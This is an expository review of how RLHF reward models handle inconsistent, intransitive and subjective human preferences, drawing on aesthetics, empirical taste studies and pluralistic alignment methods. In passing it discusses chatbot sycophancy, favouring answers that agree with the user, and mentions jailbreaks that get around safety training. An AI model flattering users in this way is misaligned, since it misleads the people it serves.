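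Most reward models cannot represent either pattern fully. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that even models that score several qualities separately usually combine the scores into one number for the final decision, which assumes transitivity. Some newer methods predict the preference within each pair directly and allow cycles.

Other experiments also show that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble. A researcher who inferred utilities from the choices would rank the gambles in the opposite order from one who used the prices. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later showed that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of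 a 10% death rate.

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering a question, from whatever considerations come to mind. Sometimes they may have no preference at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question again later.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, leaned in particular directions and were not just random noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

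These are large effects, but they don't show that the remaining ratings are closer to a true reward. The inconsistent annotators may also have had different values, in which case removing them would change whose values the data represent. Judging harm is more difficult than many labelling tasks, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better.

They also distinguish kinds of inconsistency that a standard choice model treats alike. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts because different considerations matter in each, she may have a weak but real preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. If her answer changes with the order of the responses, a reward model should not learn from that variation. Consistent answers can also be invalid measurements. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes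 it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass a repeat test even though they are answering different questions.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the goal of matching a system to people's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences by weighing their reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, against each other in a particular situation. A comparison records the resulting preference without the reasons behind it, so a model fitted to comparisons may extend them to new situations in ways that the labeller would reject.

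Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF researchers misdescribe their own data. In their account, labellers make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how well a response follows instructions or how harmless it is, and seldom report what they personally want. On this view, RLHF teaches a system an approximation of a standard, using the labels as evidence about that standard, rather than recovering a true reward from anyone's head. The right target for a chatbot would be the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this argument and adds that a preference dataset doesn't update as people and their circumstances change.

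The point about labelling fits much of the evidence. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, for example, were following instructions, so it would be odd to call the result their personal taste in robot movement. A standard of accuracy also lets a developer call sycophancy an error even when labellers consistently choose it.

But fitting one score to judgements based on a standard, rather than on preferences, still requires completeness and transitivity. The standard "A good assistant is both frank and kind" may leave the two responses to the bakery owner just as hard to compare. People may also disagree about the standard, and their pooled judgements can form cycles.

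A developer can accept most of the objection and reply that a reward only has to be a useful summary. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models and their data preparation method, takes roughly this position. It acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive and uses the Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for them. The method, which combines people and language models, looks for clusters of contradictory comparisons and corrects or down-weights those that conflict with a trusted reward model. In a check of label quality, it reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, against 81% and 76% for human annotation alone.

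Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that scalar rewards are acceptable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. They also recognise that rewards are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about a new case.

The reply is convincing where contradictions are rare or concern responses of similar quality. It is weaker as a defence of correcting the data, because down-weighting a contradictory comparison assumes it is an error. In the cycle with three consistent labellers, no comparison is an error, and discarding any of them would favour one person's ranking over another's.

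If a developer treats the reward as a summary, theoretical guarantees about a policy's performance gap no longer apply directly, because they assume a true reward. She has to judge the summary by whether it suits her purpose. Equal scores for A, B and C are adequate if she wants a chatbot to give any of the three answers, but not if she wants to predict which of two answers people will choose.

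## Aesthetic and other subjective judgements

Correcting contradictory labels makes sense when the contradictions come from mistakes, but when two labellers give opposite answers about a poem, perhaps neither is wrong.

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem, which we can call the ornate poem, is in neat rhyming couplets and full of big images, such as the goldfish chasing sunlight and dreams and an ocean growing in her heart. The other, the plain poem, has a looser rhythm, and its goldfish looks forward to fish flakes and perhaps a toy castle. It still has some ornate imagery, such as gleaming scales, and it includes a joke that a goldfish with a three-second memory finds every lap of the bowl new.

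Lambert contrasts the subjective question of which of two options is better with the factual question of who the president of the United States is. A comparison dataset records both kinds of judgement in the same way, and the Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement about either as labeller error.

### Mistakes about poems

Some disagreements about poems come from mistakes. A labeller who skims the plain poem may miss the joke about memory, find the poem flat, and change her mind when somebody points the joke out. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), warns that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies a first reading and confuses the reader's judgement. He adds that florid beauty often pleases at first but soon palls. A labeller working through a queue of comparisons may read each poem only once.

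Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings and have given the question enough thought, so each may hold the view she ought to hold. Kölbel does not think all disputes about taste are faultless. Bob may believe that Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, and a photograph could correct him.

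A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. If the ornate poem is better, the labeller who denies it believes something false, and if it is not better, the labeller who affirms it does. Either way, one of them believes something false, and believing something false is a mistake.

The argument doesn't depend on the subject being poetry, so anyone who accepts it still has to explain why disputes about poems seem different from disputes about presidents. The alternative is to reject the argument by giving up one of its assumptions. The choice affects what a true reward for poems could be.

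### What theories of taste imply about a true reward

A realist about taste accepts the argument and holds that one of the two labellers is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. This fits the usual picture of RLHF, with one true reward and some mistaken labels. Kölbel objects that if both labellers have read carefully and reasoned well, it is puzzling how either could have reached a false conclusion. Such errors would also be a problem for a developer, because even ideal labellers could mislead her. But Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realism is compatible with the kind of faultless disagreement we find in matters of taste, so the intuition that neither labeller is at fault may not rule it out.

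Hume bases the standard of taste on the joint verdict of good critics. A good critic has sound sense and a delicate taste, has practised judging art and compared many works, and is free of prejudice. To illustrate delicacy, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a cask of wine. Both find it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the cask is emptied, revealing an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

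Hume's view of taste implies that a developer should choose labellers carefully, because even a large crowd can be wrong about a wine. Good critics are hard to identify, but Hume considers who they are a question of fact. He also thinks some comparisons have clear answers. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem as absurd as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as a mountain.

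Hume allows that some differences in taste, which come from people's temperaments and the customs of their age and country, are "blameless on both sides". A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. No standard can decide between someone who likes simplicity and someone who likes ornament. Good critics might therefore disagree about which of the two goldfish poems is better while agreeing that both are better than gibberish. Hume's standard would then give only a partial ranking, which fails the completeness condition that a numerical reward requires.

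In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant holds that a person who calls a flower beautiful implies that everyone should agree. Praising its smell doesn't imply this, since the smell delights one person and gives another a headache. Someone who says that Canary wine is pleasant will accept the correction "pleasant to me", but Kant thinks it would be laughable to defend a poem as "beautiful for me". On his view, then, two labellers who disagree about a poem's beauty contradict each other.

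But Kant also denies that anyone can prove such a claim. If a poem leaves a reader cold, citing the critics' rules won't change that. A hundred admirers may make her doubt her judgement, but they cannot show that it is wrong. In Kant's example, a young poet believes his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends disagree, and he changes his mind only when practice has sharpened his taste. Kant says that the validity of such judgements does not rest on collecting votes, and collecting votes is how RLHF works. A reward model could still predict which poems will please people. Its predictions would resemble the statement "All tulips are beautiful", which Kant classes as a generalisation from judgements of taste and not as a judgement of taste itself.

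Relativists deny that there is one standard for everyone. In what Kölbel calls indexical relativism, "the ornate poem is better" means something like "I prefer the ornate poem". The labellers then don't disagree, and each labeller in a pooled dataset is answering a different question. Kölbel objects that people distinguish between saying something is better and saying they prefer it. Someone who thought on Monday that Matisse was better, and changes her mind on Wednesday after looking at more paintings, will say that her belief on Monday was false, but that she did prefer Matisse then.

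In Kölbel's own version, the labellers still disagree because they consider the same claim, but it can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. A mistake is then a belief that is false from the believer's own perspective, which blocks the last step of the argument against faultless disagreement. In RLHF notation, the reward becomes $r(x,y,z)$, where $z$ is the perspective of the person judging. Bob can still be wrong about Mai Zetterling, because his belief is false from his own perspective. But when two perspectives rank the poems differently, there is no further fact about which poem is better.

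### Measuring private and shared taste

A developer can estimate how often people differ in taste and how often they answer inconsistently by asking the same people the same questions twice. A stable difference in taste appears in both sessions, whereas random errors vary between them.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this approach with 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. The women saw 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces, rated each from 1 to 7, and did so again a week later. From these ratings the researchers estimated how much of the variation comes from some images being more popular than others, $V_S$, and how much comes from particular people consistently liking particular images more or less than others do, $V_{JS}$. The private share of taste is

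$$\frac{V_{JS}}{V_{JS}+V_S}$$

The share due to individual taste was $1.34/(1.34+0.46)$, or about 74%, for the paintings and $0.68/(0.68+1.18)$, or about 36%, for the faces. The shares rise to 79% and 44% if a rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings also counts as taste. That tendency would cancel out when a rater compares two items, so the lower figures are more relevant to RLHF.

A woman's two sets of ratings for the paintings had an average correlation of 0.71, whereas the ratings of two different women had a correlation of only about 0.2. If all disagreement were random error around one shared reward, these two correlations would be about equal.

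However, a stable difference in judgement can still come from a fault in the person judging, as when a reader consistently misses irony. None of the participants were art experts, so Hume might reply that they were not the right judges. The researchers also chose the images to vary in appeal, and a more uniform set would probably have given a higher private share.

Half of the participants rated the images as they thought other people would. The average ratings of this group and of the women who gave their own opinions had a correlation of 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. Labellers who are asked to guess the public's taste in abstract art may therefore do rather poorly.

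How much people agree depends on what they are judging. Leder and colleagues cite earlier work by Vessel and colleagues, who found more agreement about faces and landscapes than about artworks and buildings. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, models that used visual features could predict how beautiful other viewers would find a film from moment to moment, but they did worse for *Loving Vincent*, which artists painted frame by frame, than for the documentary *Home*. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that taste in voices is mostly individual. It also cites Hönekopp's earlier finding that only about half of the stable variation in ratings of faces was shared, and that this proportion depended considerably on how varied the faces were.

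People seem to acquire most of these differences. According to *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, genes have only a small effect on which faces, scenes and abstract images a person prefers. This fits Hume's remark about age and country. But people also acquire prejudices and gain practice, so we cannot tell whether a preference is blameless just from knowing that it was acquired.

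Average ratings can be very reliable even when people disagree. For one standard set of photographs, *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports an average correlation of only 0.40 between one person's beauty ratings and another's. But when the researchers split the participants into random halves, the average ratings of the two halves had a correlation of 0.976. A model could therefore predict the average ratings almost perfectly but predict any one person's ratings only moderately well.

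### How often labellers agree

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This figure fits two very different explanations. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and each labeller independently picks it with probability $q$. Two labellers then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 73% if $q$ is about 0.84. Alternatively, 84% of people may really prefer one response and 16% the other, with nobody ever making a mistake. The rate of agreement is the same. Asking each labeller again would separate the explanations, because in the first case people would often contradict themselves and in the second they never would.

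Early work on RLHF paid little attention to this difference. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. Many of the more recent papers aimed for "high-quality" text with little discussion of whether people agree on what that is. The review concluded that the field often assumed preferences are stable, universal and objective.

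People tend to agree less as a question becomes more subjective. The two people who rated clips for the BIRD benchmark, for example, agreed less about whether a movement looked natural than about whether the task was complete. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 chatbot comparisons from LMArena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena, selecting creative and everyday requests that did not depend on technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 78.8% of the comparisons. But two annotators who checked 50 of them found both answers acceptable in more than 92%.

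So most users preferred one answer, but seldom because the other failed. The check was small, and the researchers had already removed comparisons in which the user called both answers bad, which raises the figure somewhat.

Jia and colleagues also looked for a common standard behind the votes. They had GPT-4o suggest general criteria that would favour each answer in a pair, then tried to sort all the criteria into two groups by meaning. The groups had almost nothing to do with whether a criterion favoured the winner or the loser, scoring 0.001 on a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one. Some users, for instance, liked detailed answers, while others liked short ones.

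This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o was guessing at reasons the users never gave, and an automatic method that sorts criteria into two groups might easily sort them by topic. The performance of reward models is more direct evidence. The best of the seven tested scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%, but averaged only 68.7% on two sets of these subjective comparisons, where chance is 50%. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because each comparison has just one vote.

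A single vote can't distinguish a response that nearly everyone prefers from one that wins by 13 votes to 12. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by collecting 25 judgements per item, 31,250 in all, on answers to open-ended questions. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched the human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when the answers were comparable in overall quality.

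### Tests of taste in writing

Reward models might do badly on creative writing because people disagree, or because the models learned mainly to recognise errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate taste with WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, covering fiction, poetry, advertising and other genres. An automatic filter first removed texts with serious errors. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths did not differ much.

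Four conventional reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average across both languages, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best of the four reached 62.6% in English, which is far too high for chance with 1,200 pairs, so not every model was near random.

The headline result of 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning comes from one model in English. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and all three averaged about 65% across both languages. The best and worst in English are 25 points apart, though both have 7 billion parameters and come from the same project. General language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with extra reasoning did no better than the others. Writing out reasons is evidently not enough to score well, though these models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones may do better.

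The results table also suggests a copying error, because two conventional reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English average and identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. Correcting it would probably not change the main finding, since a 10-point error in one genre would move the average by little more than one point. The scores for individual genres are less reliable. Those for Chinese poetry, for example, seem to be based on only 11 test items, because nearly all of them are multiples of one eleventh, such as AceMath's 18.2% (2 out of 11).

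Length may still be a clue to which text was preferred. In English, the standard deviation of length was about three times as large for preferred texts as for rejected ones, so an unusually long text was more likely to be preferred.

The benchmark measures a taste that the annotators shared, partly because of their training. Their rubric gives 3 to a text that is original and fit for publication, and 2 to one that is well made but predictable, so a reader who enjoys a well-made conventional poem would often count as wrong. If the annotators had scored both goldfish poems 2, the researchers would have discarded the pair. Like Hume's method, the benchmark relies on the joint verdict of trained critics, and it provides little information about readers whose tastes differ without either being at fault.

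Results for stories are similar. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the preferred story out of four. The best existing model, GPT-4o acting as a judge, succeeded 66.3% of the time, and a model the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75.0%. Several conventional reward models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. One got 14.9%, so it must have been favouring qualities that made a story less likely to be labelled as preferred.

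The results show that a reward model can learn to predict these labels much better, but the labels reflect an odd mixture of human and language-model tastes. For most sets, four language models ranked the stories and people checked the ranking. People ranked the stories themselves only where the language models strongly disagreed. A person who checks a proposed ranking may accept one she would not have produced.

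### Whose taste a picture model learns

Developers of image generators often use an aesthetics model, which predicts the average rating that people would give a picture. A well-known example is the LAION aesthetics predictor of 2022. The developers of Stable Diffusion used it to select attractive pictures for training, and in 2023 Black and colleagues used its score as a reward for reinforcement learning.

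In *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), Taylor and colleagues examined whose taste this predictor had learned. On two collections of art, it gave its highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. They traced its training ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. A developer who calls the predictor's output "aesthetic quality" is applying those people's preferences to everyone who uses the generator.

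A broader group of raters would make the average more representative, but an average can still hide disagreement. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) found pictures with nearly the same average rating but very different distributions of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, a photograph of a bull terrier averaged 3.5 and one of a house averaged 3.6. Most people gave the house a middling score, while ratings of the dog clustered at the low and high ends, with hardly any near 3.5.

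An aesthetics model that predicts average ratings would rate the two photographs equally. This might be reasonable for a shared office calendar, though the photograph of the house would be a safer choice. For a person choosing a picture for her own wall, the photograph of the bull terrier is either a very good choice or a very bad one. Pombo and colleagues also found that people could estimate the average of their own ratings for a group of pictures but not how widely those ratings varied, so developers probably can't rely on noticing differences in variation by eye.

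### The pull of familiar text

Labellers may also share a liking for text that resembles what they have read before. Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this as typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They model the reward that labellers use as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the probability that a language model gives the response, stands in for its familiarity. If $\alpha$ is positive, labellers prefer the more typical of two equally good responses. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct, and got 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another.

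Training amplifies this preference. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is now proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model can write only two goldfish poems, which are equally good, and it initially writes the more familiar one 80% of the time. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the familiar poem's share rises to $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the model almost never writes the other poem.

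This may help to explain why chatbots' creative writing is so uniform. *Artificial Hivemind* found that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. But the models learned from much the same text, so they might have given similar answers even without labellers' influence. Reward models may also have learned to favour the typical style of language models. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tended to favour stories by language models over stories by people.

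A taste for the familiar is less clearly a mistake. Hume observed that we enjoy characters who resemble people of our own age and country more than those with foreign customs, and he counted this among the blameless differences of taste. If readers really enjoy familiar poems more, the extra term belongs in their reward. But labellers judge poems in isolation, while a chatbot may write the same kind of poem for millions of people. An image that pleases a labeller the first time may bore her the hundredth, and single comparisons don't measure this change.

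### What a pooled score represents

When people simply differ, merging their comparisons still produces a single score, and the question is what it measures. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the plain goldfish poem by 2 points and 40% prefer the ornate one by 6. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the plain poem wins

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.53$$

or 53% of comparisons. The average utility points the other way. The plain poem's average advantage is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 6 = -1.2$, so the ornate poem is 1.2 points ahead.

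The difference arises because each comparison counts as one vote, however strong the preference. A reader who prefers a poem by 2 points chooses it 88% of the time. If she preferred it by 6 points, she would choose it nearly 100% of the time, so the minority's stronger preference barely affects the total.

Someone who thinks one reader's points can't be compared with another's may accept majority rule. But the developer should know that she is counting votes, which the phrase "true reward" tends to hide.

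A reward model fitted to these votes scores the plain poem about 0.12 points higher, since $\sigma(0.12) \approx 0.53$. This gap describes a reader who very slightly prefers the plain poem, and the example has no such readers. A population of only such readers would also produce 53%, and in that population the plain poem would have the higher average utility. No fitting procedure can distinguish the two populations from the pooled win rate, however many votes it has.

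Training can turn this small lead into a large one. If a policy starts by writing each poem half the time, with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy writes the plain poem about 76% of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$ it writes it more than 99% of the time. At that point, the 40% of readers who strongly prefer the ornate poem almost never see it.

With more than two responses, the score ranks them by their Borda count rather than following the majority in each pair, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023. The Borda count, a voting rule, is a response's average win rate against all the responses. The result assumes that labellers compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score.

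The reason is visible in the usual loss. Let $p(a,c)$ be the pooled rate at which $a$ beats $c$, and count a response as beating itself half the time. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_c p(a,c)$$

for every response $a$. The right side is the number of responses times the Borda count of $a$. The left side increases with $\hat r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher learned reward.

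The ranking of two poems can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose we add an overwrought imitation of the ornate poem, with these utilities:

| Readers | Plain poem | Ornate poem | Overwrought poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The plain poem still beats the ornate one in 53% of comparisons. But it beats the overwrought poem only 62% of the time, because the minority prefers even overwrought writing to plain writing. The ornate poem beats the overwrought one 97% of the time, because both groups prefer it. The ornate poem now wins an average of 72% of its comparisons with the other two poems, while the plain poem wins 57%, so the ornate poem gets the higher reward.

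No reader has changed her mind about the original two poems. The new ranking happens to match the average utilities, but adding a weak imitation of the plain poem could have increased the plain poem's lead instead. Since the responses in a comparison dataset usually come from language models, the winner depends partly on what those models happened to write.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data. Differences between people are one example, but the theorem also applies to a single labeller. She may prefer the plain poem when she imagines reading it to a child and the ornate one when she imagines it on a greeting card. If the dataset records only her choices, the reward model combines her preferences for the two uses, just as it would combine the preferences of two people.

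## Methods that do without a single true reward

Standard RLHF assumes that each response has one reward, that this reward is the same for everybody, and that combining people's judgements is a neutral way to estimate it. Researchers have developed methods that drop one or more of these assumptions, and some use no reward model at all. With these methods, somebody still has to decide whose judgement counts, and how much, when people disagree.

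### A range of rewards for each response

A modest change is to have the reward model predict a range of rewards for each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the reward as a random quantity with its own distribution. The training data are still comparisons, and the model fits

$$P(A \succ B) = P(R_A > R_B)$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are draws from the two predicted distributions. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case, which we get, for example, if both distributions are independent Gumbel curves of equal width.

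The photographs of the house and the bull terrier had nearly the same average rating, but such a model could predict ratings with one peak for the house and two for the dog. A developer choosing a picture for a shared calendar could then rank pictures by the low end of their predicted ratings and pick the house.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a similar model in the 2023 paper where they proved the Borda count result. They trained it on chatbot data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Ranking responses by the low end of the predicted range made the chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

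But ordinary comparisons provide little information about the width of the range. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study anonymous votes where labellers must pick one of two responses. They prove that these votes determine the overall lean towards one response, but not how much of the disagreement is stable or how many labellers would have preferred not to choose. Asking the same labeller twice reveals how much disagreement is stable, and allowing abstentions reveals how many labellers would rather not choose. They tested this only on synthetic data.

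The goldfish poems show how much asking the same question twice can add. The plain poem won 53% of votes from a sharply divided population, and would have won the same share from a lukewarm one in which everybody slightly preferred it. If readers answer twice without remembering their first answer, they give the same answer both times 87% of the time in the divided population, but only 50% of the time in the lukewarm one.

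*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises an average loss, can use anonymous votes to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person. Pairs of votes are enough if the developer knows that the same person cast both, even if the two votes are on different prompts.

Even with an accurate range, the developer has to choose whether to rank responses by the average or the low end. Ranking by the low end gives more protection to people who would dislike a response, but the developer can't determine from the comparisons how much protection they should get.

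### A reward for each person or group

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each user's comparisons rather than one model to everybody's. Differences between users then can't create preference cycles, because each model represents only one person. But each model also learns from only that person's comparisons, so it has less data.

Grouping similar people provides more data per reward. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this without knowing in advance who belongs together. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of a language model, one for each group, and repeats two steps. It first estimates the probability that labeller $i$ belongs to group $k$:

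$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of labeller } i)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of labeller } i)}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the estimated size of the group and $P_k$ is the probability that its model gives to a choice. It then trains each model by DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose there are two groups of labellers of equal size, and the first group's model gives each of a labeller's choices a probability of 80% while the second group's gives each 40%. The probability that she belongs to the first group is 67% after one choice and 97% after five.

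The result is a set of policies, which is useful if the user's group is known. If it isn't, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one that minimizes the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own best policy.

For the two goldfish poems, let $q$ be the probability of writing the plain one. If we leave out the KL penalty, readers who prefer the plain poem by 2 points lose $2(1-q)$ on average, and readers who prefer the ornate poem by 6 points lose $6q$. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, at $q = 0.25$. The policy then writes the ornate poem three times out of four, and each group loses 1.5 points on average.

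This rule protects minorities but ignores group sizes, so the answer would be the same if only 1% of readers preferred the ornate poem. Like averaging, the rule requires comparing one group's points with another's.

Within each group, the method still assumes a single reward and the Bradley-Terry model. Personal rewards also do not reduce sycophancy. If a user likes being agreed with, a reward fitted to her choices will favour agreement even more reliably than one fitted to pooled choices from many users.

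### What three options reveal

EM-DPO requires a record of which comparisons came from the same labeller. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that no amount of data is enough to determine the distribution of preferences if each labeller gives only one two-way comparison.

Their proof uses a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes of the other half. If half of all readers prefer an ornate poem to a plain one by $g$ points, and the rest prefer the plain one by $g$ points, the ornate poem wins

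$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-g) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

of the votes, however large $g$ is. Readers who don't care about ornament at all would vote the same way.

Suppose each reader now chooses a favourite from three poems, with ornament levels of 0, 1 and 2. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model makes the chance of choosing a poem proportional to $e^{r}$. If each level of ornament is worth 2 points to half the readers and −2 to the rest, those who like ornament choose the most ornate poem 87% of the time and the middle one 12%. Those who dislike it choose the plainest poem 87% of the time and the middle one 12%. Overall, the middle poem gets 12% of the votes and the other two get 44% each. Indifferent readers would give each poem a third of the votes, so we can now tell a divided population from an indifferent one.

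A 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues generalizes this. If rewards are linear in known features and the responses vary enough, having each of an unlimited number of people choose once among three options determines the whole distribution of tastes. Two-way comparisons don't guarantee this, even with several answers per person. A pair of answers from each person can show how much tastes vary, but not every detail of their distribution.

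*When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, from MIT News, describes a related proof by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. Two-way comparisons can't reveal correlations, such as whether fans of independent films also tend to like foreign ones, but rankings of three options can, as can a combination of best-of-three and best-of-two choices. The number of answers needed does not grow exponentially with the number of options.

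Some developers already collect suitable data, such as the rankings used to train InstructGPT, but split each ranking into pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on how often each response beats each of the others, so it can't use the extra information in a full ranking.

### Choosing how to combine people

A developer who wants one policy for everybody has to combine people's preferences, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled votes is already one way to do so. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the equation behind the model's link to the Borda count to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it decades before the first reward models.

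Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out who gains influence under this method. Suppose each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with her own list of weights $w$. If the differences in features between responses, $X$, are normally distributed, the standard method learns weights proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[v(w)\,w\big], \qquad v(w) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top w)\,\big(1-\sigma(X^\top w)\big)\big]$$

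The factor $v(w)$ is the average variance of the labeller's answers. It is large for people who are often unsure and close to zero for people who are nearly always sure, so the people with the strongest preferences get the least weight. For a single pair, the variance is 0.105 if the labeller prefers one response by 2 points, but 0.0025 if she prefers it by 6.

Their alternative, the sign estimator, uses the same anonymous comparisons but changes the loss. It looks for the utility function $u$ that agrees with the most votes:

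$$\hat u = \arg\max_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(u(X_1) - u(X_2)\big)\big]$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two responses, and $Y$ is 1 if the labeller picked the first and 0 otherwise. The penalty for contradicting a vote is the same whether the predicted gap is 0.1 or 10.

Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. For example, suppose half the readers prefer the first of two poems by 4 points and half prefer the second by 2, so that readers prefer the first by 1 point on average. The first poem wins 55% of the votes, so the majority and the average agree.

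The guarantee doesn't hold without symmetry. In the example with the two goldfish poems, the ornate one has the higher average utility, but the plain one wins 53% of votes, so the sign estimator ranks it first. The estimator also fails on the example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise the standard method, where 70% of users prefer an option by 1 point and 30% dislike it intensely. The option still wins at least 51% of votes, so the sign estimator would choose it too.

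The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to the other. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the true utility. Standard RLHF disagreed with this average on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its symmetry assumption. But no real people voted, and the researchers constructed the true utilities to be linear.

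The same experiment included a grouping method similar to EM-DPO. With two groups, this method did better than standard RLHF, but it got worse with three or five, perhaps because each group had less data. The sign estimator did better than the grouping method without information about who had cast which vote.

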